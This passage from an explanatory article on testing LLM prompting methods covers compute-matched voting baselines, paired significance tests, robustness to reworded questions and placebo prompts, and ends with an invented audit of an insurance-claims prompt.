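0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 64.8%

A method that makes three calls and reaches 64% scores four points higher than a single answer but lower than simply asking the model three times.

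This calculation assumes that every question is equally hard for the model. If the model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 30% chance on the other half, its average is still 60%. A vote raises the first half to 97.2% and lowers the second to 21.6%, for an average of 59.4%. The vote's accuracy therefore needs to be measured on the actual questions.

Voting can fall short in this way in practice. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) sampled 64 answers from Qwen2.5 7B to each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. Voting raised average accuracy only from 34.2% to 36.9%, and it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions. In *Batch-of-Thought* (2026), a vote over three answers lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on a commonsense test and by 2.5 points on GPQA, at about three times the cost.

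The number of calls is only a rough measure of compute, because a critique can be much longer than an answer. Mirzaei counted every token that each method generated and compared it with a vote that generated the same number. These are the results for Qwen2.5 7B on 150 competition math problems:

| Method | Tokens per problem | Accuracy | Vote with the same number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step-by-step answer | 543 | 66.7% | 67.9% |
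| Criticise and rewrite, three rounds | 2,627 | 66.7% | 73.0% |
| Reflect and retry, three rounds | 3,206 | 63.3% | 73.5% |
| Write eight answers and pick the best | 4,335 | 71.3% | 73.7% |

In 36 such comparisons, no method was reliably better than the vote, and in ten the method was reliably worse. All ten involved a model judging or rewriting its own work. The token count favoured these methods because it left out the tokens a model must read, and a model reviewing its work has to reread earlier answers. However, the models had at most seven billion parameters, and all the problems were in mathematics.

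A method can pass this check. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) describes DOLORES, a system that runs many reasoning threads. On all four tests with Qwen3-32B, DOLORES beat a vote over repeated runs that used at least as many tokens. Voting added little on these tests because the runs tended to fail in similar ways.

It is also worth checking that the method ran. Mirzaei's smallest model was supposed to retry whenever it marked its answer wrong, but it marked every answer right and never retried. It still scored 74.0% on GSM8K, two points more than with a single step-by-step answer. In İşcan's study, the self-criticism prompt was about 4,900 tokens long, and one way of running the model would have cut it to 2,048 without warning. A log of the model's inputs and number of calls would reveal both problems.

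### Allowing for chance

A test score is an estimate from a limited set of questions, and another set would have given a slightly different one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, argues for treating such tests as experiments and reporting their uncertainty. For one run, the usual 95% margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of questions)

With 198 questions and 70% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is plus or minus 6.4 points. If two prompts are tested on different sets of 198 questions, the margin on the difference in accuracy is about nine points.

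Testing both prompts on the same questions allows a more sensitive comparison, called a paired test, because a hard question is usually hard under both. Only the questions that one prompt gets right and the other gets wrong count. Suppose that, out of 198 questions, the new prompt corrects 20 wrong answers and spoils 10 right ones, a gain of five percentage points. If the prompt made no real difference, each of those 30 changes would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10, in either direction, would then be about 0.10. This is the p-value, which researchers usually want below 0.05.

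The same five-point gain can be strong or weak evidence:

| Answers corrected | Answers spoiled | Gain in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5.1 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 10 | 5.1 | 0.10 |
| 60 | 50 | 5.1 | 0.39 |

The p-value of 0.10 in the middle row doesn't show that the prompt is useless, because the data fit anything from no effect to a gain of about ten points. If the same pattern held over twice as many questions, with 40 corrected and 20 spoiled, the p-value would fall to about 0.01.

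Changing a prompt commonly changes the results on many individual questions. Cheng and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same accuracy on GSM8K with eight worked examples as with none. But with the examples, the model got 92 questions right that it had missed without them, and missed 91 that it had gotten right, so 183 results changed for a net gain of one.

Some answers change between runs because of random sampling, even when the prompt stays the same. To find out how many, a user can run the old prompt twice and compare the answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar null test, which compares two samples from the same model. If the two runs of the old prompt differ on 25 questions, 30 changes under a new prompt are unremarkable.

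Averaging several answers to each question removes much of this noise, as Meincke and colleagues did with 25 tries per question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates that on a 164-question programming test, the difference between two models must typically reach 11 points to be statistically significant if the comparison is unpaired, eight if it is paired, and two to four if it is paired and the answers are averaged. Repeated answers can't make up for a narrow choice of questions, though.

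Testing many prompts also makes a false positive more likely. If someone tests seven useless prompts, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 is about 30% (1 − 0.95⁷). In one of Mirzaei's settings, a single step-by-step answer beat its baseline by 5.7 points, with a 95% range of 0.4 to 11.1, but correcting for the seven methods tested raised the p-value to 0.20. *evalci* (2026), which presents a free tool for such tests, reports that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard were not significant after correction.

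The simplest protection against a false gain is to choose the best wording on one set of questions and measure its gain on another. A small pilot is good for finding bugs but can't establish a gain. İşcan's self-criticism prompt led by 14 points in a pilot of seven problems, a difference of one problem, and the lead disappeared in a test on 163 problems.

### Rewording the prompt and the questions

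People who use a prompt will paraphrase it and make typos in their questions. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) measured how such changes affect accuracy by altering the questions in six multiple-choice tests without changing the right answers. People and a language model checked the altered questions and found that 99.8% kept all the crucial information.

The table shows the largest drop in accuracy within each group of changes, in percentage points, averaged over the six tests.

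| Model | Typos, missing words, odd spacing | Quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around the text | Added personas, emotional appeals or explanations | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These are the worst results in each group, so a typical change does less harm. Still, a single kind of change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. Two prompts with similar scores could plausibly switch rank just as easily.

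Written reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 slightly less sensitive to typos, missing words and extra spaces:

| | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without written steps | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 |
| With written steps | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 |

The steps reduced the drop by only 0.41 points. Romanou and colleagues suggest that reasoning protects a model only when the reasoning stays intact. For example, a model that misreads a garbled word in its first step may build the rest of its argument on the mistake. As evidence, they had GPT-5 rate the quality of the written steps. The ratings fell when the questions were garbled, and better-rated steps more often led to right answers. The explanation is plausible, but the ratings are weak evidence for it because GPT-5 could see the correct answer and may have marked down reasoning that led to a different one.

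To test a new prompt, a user can write the instruction in three or four different ways and add realistic errors to some of the questions. The user should compare the gain in each version, not the raw accuracy, because errors in the questions lower accuracy under any prompt. Writing each of 200 questions in five ways still gives only 200 independent questions, so the analysis should treat all versions of a question as one group.

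### Using a placebo prompt

A placebo prompt has the same length, layout and number of calls as the new prompt but leaves out the instruction that is supposed to help, just as a placebo pill in a drug trial leaves out the active ingredient. In *Form, Not Content?*, İşcan (2026) requires the new prompt to beat first the baseline and then the placebo.

In the earlier study, İşcan compared the self-criticism prompt with two controls. One kept the prompt's headings but removed the instructions under them. The other was a placebo of about the same length that gave ordinary programming advice. İşcan used software tests to check whether each program worked.

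| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B, solved in at least one of eight tries | Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved in one try |
|---|---|---|
| Task alone | 34.8% | 95.1% |
| Placebo | 54.3% | 96.9% |
| Headings alone | 56.7% | 95.7% |
| Full self-criticism prompt | 56.7% | 95.7% |

Self-criticism seems to raise the small model's score by 22 points over the task alone. The placebo raises it by 19.5 points, and the headings raise it by the full 22. The full prompt scores 2.4 points higher than the placebo, with a 95% range from −4.3 to 9.2, so a modest benefit is still possible. Claude's results add little evidence because it solved almost everything without help.

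The small model's figures also apply only if someone can pick out the one working program among eight. İşcan didn't measure how often a single try succeeded with the headings or the placebo.

*Form, Not Content?* used the same approach for prompts that carry information from failed tests into a new attempt. On 40 programming tasks that small models had found especially hard, the models solved 10 with error information and 12 with placebos that had the useful content removed. A successful retry therefore isn't enough to prove that the feedback helped. The difference of two tasks doesn't show that the placebo was better, and larger models may make better use of an error message.

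A placebo can also explain a loss. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) examined models that did worse after reading several proposed solutions than when they solved the problem afresh. Similarly long solutions to unrelated problems caused much of the same loss. In that condition, 104 of the 192 wrong answers matched an answer from one of the unrelated solutions.

A prompt that beats the baseline but only ties with its placebo can still be worth using. Its author is probably wrong about why it works, though, and a shorter prompt may work as well.

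### An invented audit

This example and its figures are invented. An insurance company wants its model to calculate claim payments. A consultant offers this self-monitoring prompt: "List the figures you rely on, rate your confidence in each step, then review your answer and correct any errors." The method uses three model calls per question. On 200 past claims, accuracy rose from 62% to 78%, and the consultant advertises a gain of 16 points.

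The 62% baseline came from an old company prompt with four worked examples. With only the question, the model scores 69%, so the gain falls to nine points.

**Reading the answers.** The marking program accepts "1200" but not "1,200 euros", and the plain question produces more answers of the second kind. Correcting the program to accept both reduces the gain to five points, with the plain question scoring 75% and the new prompt 80%.

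The new prompt's three calls use about as many tokens as three plain answers. A majority vote over three plain answers scores 78%, so two points of the gain remain when compute is matched.

A two-point gain on 200 claims could easily be chance, because it is a net difference of only four answers. The new prompt corrected 14 of the vote's answers and spoiled 10, which gives a p-value of 0.54. The company therefore runs both methods on 2,000 other claims. The new prompt scores 80% and the vote 78%, with 140 answers corrected and 100 spoiled. The p-value is about 0.01, and the plausible gain is between 0.5 and 3.5 points, so the new prompt is probably slightly more accurate than the vote.

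The small gain doesn't depend on the prompt's exact wording. Four paraphrases of the prompt improve on the vote by 1.5 to 2.2 points, and adding typing errors to the claims makes little difference.

The company writes a placebo prompt of the same length that also uses three calls. It asks the model to restate the claim, write an answer and then copy that answer into a tidy final form, and it doesn't mention confidence, checking or errors. The placebo scores 79.6%, 0.4 points below the consultant's prompt. The consultant's prompt could plausibly be anywhere from 1 point worse to 1.8 points better than the placebo.

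| Source of the advertised gain | Points |
|---|---|
| The old worked examples | 7 |
| Answers the program couldn't read | 4 |
| Extra attempts | 3 |
| The prompt's form, including its separate calls | 1.6 |
| The instructions to track confidence and review the answer | 0.4 |
| **Total** | **16** |

The company can get most of the improvement by dropping the old examples and repairing the marking program, neither of which adds any cost per claim. Whether to triple the number of calls for another three to five points depends on how much a wrong payment costs. The consultant's prompt also produces confidence ratings, which none of these tests covered. If wrong payments tend to get lower ratings, the company could use the ratings to decide which claims a person should check, even though the prompt barely improves the answers.
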